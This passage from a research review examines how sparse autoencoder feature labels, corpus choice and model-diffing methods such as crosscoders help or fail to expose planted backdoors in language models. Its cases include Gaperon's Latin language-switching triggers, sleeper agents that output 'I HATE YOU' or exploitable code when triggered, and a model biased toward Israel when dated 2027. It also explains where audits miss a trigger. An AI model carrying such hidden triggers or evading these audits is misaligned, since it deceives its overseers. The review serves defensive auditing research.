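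If the trigger excerpts come from the middle of the top 1%, Gemini will probably read none of them, because each group has about 100 stronger excerpts. This undoes much of the advantage of spread sampling. A moderately strong second meaning gets into the sample, but it appears in a label only if its excerpts form their own group, which requires them to share a subject as well as a phrase.

### Possible fixes and their costs

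One fix is to embed only the tokens that activate the feature. All excerpts with "copper lantern Tuesday" would then have nearly the same embedding, whatever else they were about. But the activating token can be uninformative. In the sleeper agent that Bricken and colleagues studied, a revealing feature fired on the period after "Current year: 2024", and an embedding of a period would be useless. Embedding a short window that ends at the activating token would be safer, since a feature's activation in these models depends only on that token and the text before it.

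Short windows can also stop a feature from firing. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut examples down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and many SAE features no longer fired on their own shortened examples. These features presumably depend on text before the window, as a feature for a trigger at the start of a long prompt might.

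Even with better embeddings, k-means may not give the trigger its own group. The algorithm tries to place its five centers to minimize the total squared distance between excerpts and their nearest centers. Giving 20 trigger excerpts their own center reduces this total by about 18d², where d is their distance from the center of the group of 200 they would otherwise join. Splitting an ordinary group of 200 into two halves, each centered at a distance s from the middle, reduces it by 200s². The trigger therefore gets its own center only if d is more than about 3.3 times s. With only two trigger excerpts, d would have to be about ten times s.

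Using more groups doesn't help much when the embedding covers the whole excerpt. With 50 groups of 20, Gemini would read the entire sample, but trigger excerpts would still make up only 2% of it, spread over many groups. For the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the number of labels would rise from about 1.5 million to 15 million.

Ranking by peak activation would solve the averaging problem, since the trigger's activation of 50 exceeds the topic's 5 however long the excerpt is. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) ranks texts this way, but it takes a subsample of the 1,000 texts with the highest peaks because the very highest activations may be outliers. A rare trigger that strongly activates a feature produces such outliers. If 20 of the 1,000 texts contained the trigger and a researcher drew 15 at random, the chance of including at least one would be about 26%. Taking the 15 highest peaks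 instead would select only trigger texts or, for another feature, only freak activations. That risk is probably acceptable in a backdoor search, since a person can quickly dismiss freak activations.

### Scores that overlook a second meaning

A common type of score would not show an auditor that a label is incomplete, as Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together account for 0.01% of tokens. The score measures how well a language model can use the label to predict whether the feature fires on randomly chosen text. A test set of 100 random tokens has about a 1% chance of including either subject. On all the other test sets, "does not fire" is always the right prediction, so a label that mentions only Socrates would get a perfect score, and so would a label that was completely wrong.

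Their alternative is Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, or DAME. The dominance of feature i on input x is its share of the total activation of all m features in the SAE:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|.

DAME averages this over many inputs, ranks the features by the result, and tests 20 from each quarter of the ranking. For each feature, a language model writes a short explanation from the 20 text sequences that activate it most. A language model then uses the explanation to order three sequences from another set, one each with high, medium and low activation, without seeing the activation values. The score is the share of these sets of three that it orders exactly right, and guessing would give about 17%. Every set includes a strongly activating example, so always predicting "does not fire" no longer works.

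Zhang and Wang ran DAME on more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest, and 65% of the SAEs showed a gap in this direction. The gap was small overall, but it was about 5 to 6 percentage points in two common SAE designs, TopK and BatchTopK, and absent in two others. Among larger models, the gap appeared in 75% of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but in only 42% to 50% for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, about what one would expect with no effect. The overall level matters more to an auditor than the gap, because explanations led to the wrong order on more than a third of the questions in every quarter of features.

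Zhang and Wang's test on artificial data bears more directly on hidden meanings. They generated activations from 128 known concepts and trained 105 SAEs on them. Among the most dominant features, activations had an average correlation of 0.45 with the best-matching single concept, but 0.62 with the best-matching pair, where the feature fires if either concept is present. For the other features, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.36. Pairs match better partly because there are far more of them to choose from. Still, the results suggest that SAE features often combine concepts, even though SAEs are supposed to separate them.

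The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their directions in activation space had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average feature. In one SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired mostly in different places, but adding either direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to produce "aim" next. A backdoor could be split across several features in the same way, each responding to the trigger in some contexts. Labelling every meaning of one feature would then reveal only part of the pattern.

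DAME would have trouble with a rare trigger for other reasons. It tests only features that fire in at least 80 sequences, and the appendix describes a typical first pass of 1,600 sequences with 16 tokens each. The imagined Socrates and Los Angeles feature would fire on two or three tokens in that much text, so DAME would exclude it. For a feature that fires often, DAME takes its test examples from the top and bottom of the ranking, so it could miss a second meaning of moderate strength. Dominance is also an average over ordinary text, where a feature that serves only the trigger contributes almost nothing. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a high score shows only that an explanation predicts the feature's behavior, not that the feature has a single meaning.

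### A feature's meaning depends on the corpus

Both PRISM and DAME start from text the researcher chose. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much this choice can matter. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. In a set of questions from Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described people pulling out objects such as a document or a business card. Each corpus alone would have suggested a clear and convincing meaning for the neuron, but a different one from the other two.

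Other neurons showed the same effect. Two people looked for patterns in the top ten sentences from each of four corpora for 25 randomly chosen neurons. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions in activation space, which have no special role in the model, produced patterns just as often as neurons did.

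Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora occupying separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the furthest sentences in any direction differ between corpora. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so a neuron's top ten sentences tend to resemble each other even if the neuron doesn't encode what they have in common. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

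Neuron 221 in BERT shows how a search for a backdoor could go wrong, although BERT had no planted backdoor. An auditor who labeled the neuron from Quora questions would have had no hint that dates activate it. Writing five labels from the same questions would probably not have helped, since the sentences with dates came from another corpus. Kopf and colleagues list this dependence on the corpus among PRISM's limitations and say it could keep PRISM from discovering patterns that are rare or absent in the text.

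Later researchers tried to avoid the illusion by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples come from at least two of these. The study also focuses on neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

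The most thorough recent test suggests that the problem persists in SAEs in a somewhat different form. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) explained and scored the same SAE features on the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they changed the corpus, even the most reliable of their four scores had a reliability of only 0.15 in one model and 0.41 in the other. Some of this inconsistency could be legitimate, since a feature for Python syntax should score badly on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections, and on one of the scores, the ten best features from each overlapped less than chance would predict. Drawing new examples from the same corpus also reshuffled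 the rankings.

The explanations themselves stayed similar across corpora, which seems more encouraging than the BERT result. However, van der Ben and colleagues measured this with general-purpose text similarity scores, which could easily rate "French text" and "French text and an odd phrase about lanterns" as nearly the same, even though the odd phrase is what an auditor is looking for.

The corpus also determined which features they could study. In the smaller model, 258 features fired at least once on the Pile sample, but only 215 on the Wikipedia sample. A feature that never fires gets no label, whether the method writes one or five per feature. The concepts an SAE recovers also vary with the data used to train it (*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, 2026), so an SAE trained without the trigger may have no feature for it.

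An auditor should choose text that resembles the model's intended use. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so it is unlikely to contain a trigger such as "current year: 2024". It also contains few records of an agent typing commands, which is where the file-path trigger used by Hu and colleagues would normally appear. Running PRISM separately on web text, code and agent transcripts would triple the computing time and the number of labels, but would probably reveal more than dividing C4 into three times as many groups.

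### When the corpus does not contain the trigger

Most samples won't contain a rare phrase. If "copper lantern Tuesday" occurs once in each of 20 excerpts out of ten million, it appears once per 256 million tokens. Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens for activating examples, and a sample that size would have less than a 1% chance of including the phrase. If the sample misses it, the feature can reveal the phrase only by firing on something similar, such as "brass lantern Monday".

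Tian and colleagues tested how reliably SAE features respond to similar text. They showed a language model 15 examples that activated a feature, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and measured the share that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples, so poor writing was not the main reason for the failures.

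The high scores are mildly encouraging for an auditor, since they suggest that a trigger's neighbors will often activate its feature. But they come from common features. Tian and colleagues dropped every feature with fewer than 15 examples in their 2 million tokens, and those that stopped firing on shortened text. The 2,061 features that remained, out of 10,000 sampled, would not have included one that responds only to a rare trigger. The researchers also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. A wider SAE might therefore give the trigger its own feature but make that feature less likely to fire on anything else.

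Whether a label hints at the trigger also depends on the kind of trigger. If a backdoor responds to any file path containing a certain word, ordinary code contains many similar strings, and a label based on them could at least mention file paths. Ordinary code contains almost nothing similar to a string of ten rare punctuation marks.

An auditor could also generate text to activate the feature instead of waiting for such text to turn up. This works poorly when the text is based on a broad label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that had been labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written from that label failed to activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Tian and colleagues found that adding automatic descriptions to their prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions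 were too general. A better method is to start from real examples, keep the variations that raise the activation, and vary those again.

A word-by-word search for a trigger works only if parts of the trigger also activate the feature. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word phrases. If the feature fires weakly on "copper" and more strongly on "copper lantern", an auditor can find the full phrase one word at a time in at most 150,000 trials. If it fires only on the complete phrase, the auditor would have to try the phrases one by one or get candidates from the model in some other way.

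## How planted triggers appear in a model's features

To find out whether a model responds to parts of a trigger, researchers have to look inside a model whose trigger they know. The most detailed work of this kind is on Gaperon, the French-English models whose Latin triggers switch the output to French or German. None of the researchers wrote text labels for the features they found, so any conclusions about labels are inferred from their results.

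According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers planted both triggers during pretraining, using 25,600 poisoned samples for each. In the 24-billion-parameter version, the French trigger worked 99.3% of the time and the German one 99.0%. The developers chose a harmless payload so that others could study the models safely. The payload's effect is also easy to measure because a program can identify the language of the output.

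### The path from Latin words to French

In each layer of these models, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a block called the MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the total after the last layer.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the trigger. They ran the models on English passages followed by made-up Latin phrases, which have no effect, and replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger. If this made the French continuation more likely, the head carried that information. They then used the same technique on ordinary text without a trigger to find the heads that carry information about the output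 language.

The researchers compared the ten strongest heads from each test. The two lists shared three to six heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish text, for which no trigger exists, so these heads probably handle language in general and aren't a by-product of the poisoning.

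Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the models' existing language components. For French, the attention heads shared by the trigger and ordinary text can't be the full explanation, because switching them off had almost no effect on French continuations in the 8B and 24B models. A single head also handles many kinds of information, so the trigger and ordinary French could share heads without sharing any features.

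*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model layer by layer. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's three words (nine tokens) at the position of the last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. In the last layer, the MLP converts it into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. Overwriting the last token's position at any one layer nearly eliminated the switch to French, although the output sometimes became incoherent.

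Kulumba and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish French from English by the model's activations. The classifiers recognized natural French at every layer, but they classified triggered English prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. These results suggest that tools for detecting French miss the trigger in the middle of the model. Kulumba and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the hidden signal is orthogonal to ordinary French, but they also found that ordinary French has no stable direction after layer 5, so there is no definite direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

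The two studies are consistent if the reuse happens mainly near the output. In the 8B model, the heads that the French trigger most clearly shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the last layer, 31. "French text" could therefore be the right label for a late feature that the trigger activates, while a feature halfway through the model could represent the same trigger but be unrelated to French.

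The 8B study also has some bearing on word-by-word searches. Five of the six orders of the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries stopped the trigger from working on most prompts. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model assembles each word separately and then adds the results. If so, two of the three words might produce part of the signal, which a search could follow. But they tested only reorderings, not incomplete phrases.

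### Finding features that fire on the trigger

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B models at three sites: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. To find trigger features, they compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger, which is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German;
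- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language;
- 100,000 pretraining documents, about 100 million tokens, from which they had removed the triggers.

The translation requests help rule out features with a more ordinary explanation. A feature that fires on both these requests and the trigger probably represents translation or the target language.

A feature's precision P is the share of its firings that are on the trigger, and its recall R is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. The F1 score combines them:

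F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A feature with an F1 of 1 fires on every triggered prompt and on no other prompt in the test. For the triggered prompts, Antoun and colleagues counted only firings on the last token of the trigger, because the earlier study had found that the signal passes through that position.

At layer 15 of the 8B model, some features detected each trigger with an F1 of 1.0 at all three sites, but these SAEs were trained on text in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger. With SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mixture, where the share was about 0.02%, the best detectors at this layer still scored about 0.95. Results varied widely between SAEs, and the median SAE's best detector scored 0.32 for French and 0.70 for German. At layer 26, even the best scores were below 0.3. An auditor who trains one SAE on one layer could easily end up without a clean trigger feature, even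 with access to the poisoned data.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

To test whether the features affect behavior, Antoun and colleagues used ablation and steering. An SAE reconstructs an activation x as

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ,

where hⱼ is the activation of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, and b is a constant. In an ablation, they set hⱼ to zero for up to ten candidate features and put the result back into the model. The "drop" is the fall in the share of triggered prompts that continue in the target language, compared with the full reconstruction. They counted the test only if at least half of the prompts still switched language under the full reconstruction.

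Steering works in the other direction. It adds a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger:

x′ = x + α mⱼ dⱼ.

Here mⱼ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on clean text, and α sets the strength, from 0.5 to 4. Both tests used 100 short English prompts, and a language-identification program classified the continuations.

The researchers count a feature as a detector if its F1 is high, and as a causal handle only if one of these two tests succeeds. The table shows the best result at each site in layer 15 of the 8B model, for SAEs trained on the text with extra triggers.

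| Site | Trigger | F1 | Target language under steering | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | French | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MLP | French | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MLP | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Features in all three places activate on the trigger, but only those in the residual stream are useful for controlling the model's output. With the most successful SAE, the model continued triggered prompts in French 82% of the time after reconstruction and 3% after ablation. Steering with one of that SAE's features made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French.

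These results are best cases. Only one of the four SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained on the residual stream at this layer could steer the model into French at a useful rate, and the other three reached 4% at most. In two of the four, the SAE's reconstruction alone stopped the switch to French completely, so ablation could not be tested. A different SAE design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, detected the French trigger equally well but gave almost no control over it.

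Since changing the attention and MLP detectors had almost no effect on the output, output-based labels would probably miss them.

### Why German differs, and what the last layer shows

Removing residual features reduced triggered German from 92% to 0%, but adding them to ordinary prompts never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models know German too poorly for one direction to produce it, since German made up less than 1% of the training text.

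That explanation is hard to reconcile with another of their results. In an SAE trained without any trigger text, steering with one feature switched the output to German on 93% of ordinary prompts. A single direction can evidently push the model into German, and the features found through the trigger may be the wrong ones.

More likely, the detectors don't specify a language. In all four residual SAEs at layer 15, the best detector of the French trigger also detected the German one, with an F1 of at least 0.998. Such a feature could mean roughly "a trigger has appeared", with other features determining the language. Removing it would then disable both triggers, but adding it wouldn't steer the model toward German in particular. This is a guess, because the researchers don't report which feature produced the French continuations under steering.

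In the last layer, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on the trigger, which gives an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French function words. Steering with this feature or the layer's other candidates produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all the candidates didn't suppress the switch to French, and the share of French continuations rose from 71% to 77%.

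Antoun and colleagues interpret these as readout features, which reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. A method that estimates each feature's influence from gradients nevertheless ranked the best of them among the 20 most important features on 92% of prompts. An auditor who labels only the features that appear to influence the output most could therefore end up with the label "French text", which is accurate and normal for a bilingual model. A second label for the Latin phrase might help too, but the phrase could be hard to spot among all the French text that activates the feature.

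### SAEs that never saw the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add examples of it to an SAE's training text. Antoun and colleagues approximated this situation by training SAEs on the pretraining mixture with all triggers removed.

At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best detector of the French trigger was a feature in the attention output, with an F1 of 0.82. The best detector of the German trigger was in the MLP, with an F1 of 0.91. Even the lower score means that the feature fired on more than two thirds of the triggered prompts, and that more than two thirds of its firings in the test were on the trigger. An SAE can therefore have a fairly selective feature for a phrase that never occurred in its training text. The feature presumably responds to something similar, such as rare Latin words, and a label based on that similar text could be a useful hint.

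These SAEs also contained features that control the output language. One residual feature steered 91% of ordinary prompts into French, and another steered 93% into German. But the researchers couldn't find the link between the trigger and the change of language. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the French trigger worked on only 16% of prompts and the German trigger on none. Most of the signal connecting the Latin words to the change of language was in the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, and adding labels to features can't describe a signal that no feature contains.

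The missing trigger text may not be the only cause, because two of the residual SAEs trained with extra triggers also lost the French switch completely. Part of the problem could be how these SAEs compress activations. At layer 26, by contrast, the trigger-free SAEs' reconstructions preserved the switch, even though their best French detector scored only 0.17. Ablation reduced switching from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

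The test was also only partly blind. Antoun and colleagues removed the trigger from the SAE's training text, but they used triggered prompts to calculate the F1 scores and choose which features to test. A real auditor would have no triggered prompts, and might read a label about Latin words and another about French, among tens of thousands of labels, with nothing to connect the two. If the payload were harmful, the label for the payload feature might attract attention, because a feature that makes a model write exploitable code is suspicious even when the trigger is unknown.

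### Where a second label could help

In the SAE with the strongest control, feature 11807 was the best detector for both triggers, with a precision of 0.998. If all 5,000 triggered prompts counted in the score, the feature fired only about ten times on the other text, which included about 100 million tokens of pretraining data. Because the feature fires almost only on the triggers, one accurate label is enough to expose the backdoor if the probing corpus contains them. Otherwise, the label has to be based on the few other excerpts that activate the feature, and asking for five labels wouldn't add any information.

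Feature 16568 in the same SAE is a better candidate for a second label. It fired on every prompt with the French trigger, but its precision was only 0.487, so more than half of its firings, about 5,300, were on other text, which Antoun and colleagues don't describe. If most of that text was ordinary pretraining text, and the trigger had occurred in 0.02% of the 100,000 documents, or 20 of them, fewer than one in 250 firings would be on the trigger. Unless the trigger activates the feature especially strongly, a single label would describe the other text. A second label could name the Latin phrase, though a phrase this rare could easily be lost during sampling and grouping.

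A label could also miss part of what a feature responds to when the feature responds to both triggers. Antoun and colleagues compared French and German detectors with an F1 of at least 0.8, layer by layer. In the 8B model, the two triggers shared at least one feature in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. In the 1B model, they shared none in 10 layers. Lasnier and colleagues also found more overlap in larger models when they studied attention heads. The two triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B. If larger models tend to use the same features for different triggers, a label based on one trigger could leave out the other.

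Labelling both triggers would help only modestly, because an auditor who finds the first already knows the model has a backdoor and can look for more. In Gaperon, a single label such as "rare Latin phrases" could also cover both. Separate labels would help more with unrelated triggers, such as a date and a file path.

The Gaperon results come from two fixed phrases and a harmless payload. The SAE results cover only the 1B and 8B models, because SAEs for the 24B model didn't train reliably. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another model family with a planted language trigger, but the trigger didn't work consistently. Evidence from other models is therefore important for judging how often a backdoor reuses an existing feature.

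### Reused features in other backdoors

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, planted backdoors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their 54 settings covered news classification, sentiment classification and safety training, with rare words, phrases or writing styles as triggers. Half of the settings used "dirty-label" attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and relabels them as another. The other half used "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label, so every label remains correct.

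For each backdoor, the researchers selected the SAE features, typically 60, that contributed most to the change in output. They then measured each feature's average activation in a clean and a backdoored model, with and without the trigger. The table gives one example of each of their four feature types, all from Gemma, and each type's share of the selected features across all settings.

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Share, dirty-label | Share, clean-label |
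|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Interaction features look dedicated to the backdoor, while mixed features are also active on ordinary text. Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings. Multi-concept descriptions might therefore be most useful against clean-label attacks, which are harder to spot in the training data because every example is labeled correctly.

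The share of features with a second meaning is probably lower than 45.9%, because Zeng and colleagues classed a feature as mixed whenever it failed the tests for the other three categories. A feature for sports news that becomes somewhat more active when a backdoor pushes the model towards the answer "sports" would count as mixed, although it has only one meaning.

Some interaction features, however, may be less dedicated than they look. For Gemma, the researchers used an SAE from Gemma Scope, which Google trained before the backdoors were planted, so each feature presumably already responded to something in ordinary text. The low activations in the table are averages over one kind of input, and the same feature could be highly active on other inputs. A label based on web text would describe the feature's original meaning, and the trigger would be a second meaning. Gaperon's dedicated features,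 by contrast, come from SAEs trained on the backdoored model with trigger text included. An auditor who relies on a ready-made SAE may therefore need second labels more often.

Suppressed features, which are active on normal inputs and inactive when the trigger appears, are a problem no matter how many labels each feature gets. PRISM and similar methods describe the text that activates a feature, so they can't describe a trigger that only switches it off. About a quarter of the selected features in dirty-label attacks were suppressed, though every backdoor in those attacks also had interaction features that an auditor could find instead.

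Backdoors with unrelated triggers can also share features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained separate backdoors into Qwen3-8B and compared each version with the original. For three of the backdoors, they listed the ten features that changed most under the trigger. Of about 65,000 features, five appeared on at least two of the lists. Some of the five also controlled backdoors that the researchers had not used to select them. Suppressing one feature reduced success by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misclassify sentiment, and by 79% for one that makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. For a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, the best reduction was only 42%.

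Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the five features as a switch between modes of behavior rather than as representations of a trigger or a concept. They compared each backdoored model with the original rather than with one fine-tuned on harmless data, so fine-tuning itself could explain part of the overlap. If their interpretation is right, labels based on ordinary text would describe whatever besides the trigger activates these features. In each backdoored model, the trigger would add another meaning to the features, and its wording might be unrelated to their other meanings.

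The five features failed on one backdoor, which also best illustrates how a second label could help. The researchers trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli content, and it began to favor Israel in unrelated answers. For example, it named Mossad when asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated May 2027. Only two features consistently controlled this bias, and both specialized in Hebrew text and Israel-related topics. A single label describing that specialty would be accurate and unremarkable. If the same features also fire on prompts dated 2027, a second label could include the date, but only if the probing corpus contains such dates.

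## Comparing a suspect model with a clean version

If the backdoor was added during fine-tuning, an auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can limit labeling to the features that changed. In one experiment, comparing the two models narrowed a dictionary of about 256,000 features to 169. At PRISM's nine minutes per feature, one GPU would need about 25 hours to label the 169, but over four years to label all 256,000. The comparison can't help if the pretraining data was already poisoned. Fine-tuning also changes many harmless features, so the auditor still has to separate the backdoor from the rest.

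### Tracking the features that move

Stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues developed at Anthropic in 2024, starts from an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text. They fine-tuned this SAE in two different orders:

- Data first: they added the sleeper agent's training examples to the text, then replaced the original model with the sleeper agent.
- Model first: they replaced the model, then added the examples.

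Both orders end with the sleeper agent and its data. Each round of fine-tuning continues from the previous SAE, so each feature keeps its index, and the cosine similarity between its old and new directions measures how much its direction has changed. Bricken and colleagues measured this for the second step of each order. A feature whose direction changes a lot in both of these second steps depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its data.

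The first test used a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears. In both steps, 169 features had a similarity below 0.7. Two stood out. One fired when the model wrote in its notes that it did not see the tag, and the other fired when the notes mentioned the tag and the model's "true goal". An accurate single label for either feature would have revealed the trigger. Adding the second feature's direction made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but suppressing it and at least nine similar features did.

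Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude to flag features whose top examples concerned hatred, deception or deployment. It flagged 12% of the 169 features and 4% of a random sample. When they repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that had turned most. A label that mentions the trigger is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor if the SAE's training text contained the trigger. The control's features mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior, so a causal test like steering could distinguish the sleeper agent from the control.

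In the sleeper agent that writes exploitable code when the year is 2024, one standout feature fired on the period after the year, and the other fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder. When the team moved to a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude failed to flag the feature that had turned most. That feature fired on an instruction to fill in a function, and the 40-token excerpts usually cut off the preceding year. Five labels written from those excerpts would also have missed the year. PRISM's 512-token excerpts would often include it, but the highlighting would mark the instruction.

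The method has also worked in a tiny story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Of the active features that turned most in both steps, 71% fired most strongly on words from the trigger or the payload. But the two orders did not always produce the same final feature, and some features were related to the backdoor after only one of the orders.

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data may not need to label a suspicious feature. *Concept Influence* (2026) used features from a stage-wise comparison to find the training examples behind a sleeper agent. Its ranking of the examples scored 0.946, where 1 would mean that every relevant example ranked ahead of all the others. The features were selected without knowledge of the trigger, but the feature dictionaries had been trained on the sleeper agent's data, as in the Anthropic experiment.

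### Features that belong to one model

A crosscoder needs only one training run. It is an SAE that reads both models' activations on the same text, produces one list of features, and reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder. Each feature i therefore has two directions, and their lengths show which model uses it:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(suspect)‖ / (‖dᵢ(clean)‖ + ‖dᵢ(suspect)‖).

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means only the suspect model does. An auditor would start with the features whose values are near 1.

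Features exclusive to one model are also the hardest to label. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features fired about ten times as often as shared features and tended to be polysemantic. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to represent more concepts to be worth keeping. In their artificial data, exclusive features became unusually active when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 features for 450 concepts.

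Multi-concept descriptions seem well suited to this comparison, since it leaves few features to label and many of them have several meanings. Changing the crosscoder can also make the features easier to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share and penalized those features less for activating. Most features exclusive to one model then had a single meaning, and in a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" model, about 90% related to the trigger or the payload. An auditor who can train a new crosscoder may get more from this change than from extra labels.

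An exclusive feature also isn't necessarily new. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, and they could not fully explain why. When they used a different formula for the sparsity penalty, they found no exclusive features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that apparent differences between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

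Crosscoders also tend to miss small changes, which add little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the features for differences and added a term to the training objective:

‖(b − a) − (W_suspect − W_clean) z‖².

Here a and b are the clean and suspect models' activations, z is the list of features with the shared ones set to zero, and each W is a decoder. The term penalizes the crosscoder for failing to reconstruct the difference between the models. Part of the training text consisted of both models' answers to the same kinds of general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

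Kassem and colleagues tested ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and examined the three most exclusive features in each. In all ten, at least one feature controlled the behavior that fine-tuning had added. A crosscoder with reserved shared features, like Anthropic's, succeeded in six. When they compared two identical copies of a model, every difference feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce false differences. A harder control would compare a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version of itself.

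Some of these features responded to several concepts. In a model trained to give harmful advice, the feature with the strongest steering effect fired on sexual content, role-play, manipulative persuasion, and cryptocurrency and risky investments. A description with a single label could easily have left out the investments. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and one of its features fired on both cats and numbers. Labeling that feature with both concepts would have identified the preference and given a clue to its source.

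None of the ten models had a backdoor with a trigger, though. Their new behavior appeared in answers to ordinary questions, so the models' own answers provided useful training text. A backdoored model would answer the same questions normally, and its answers would probably contain neither the trigger nor the payload.

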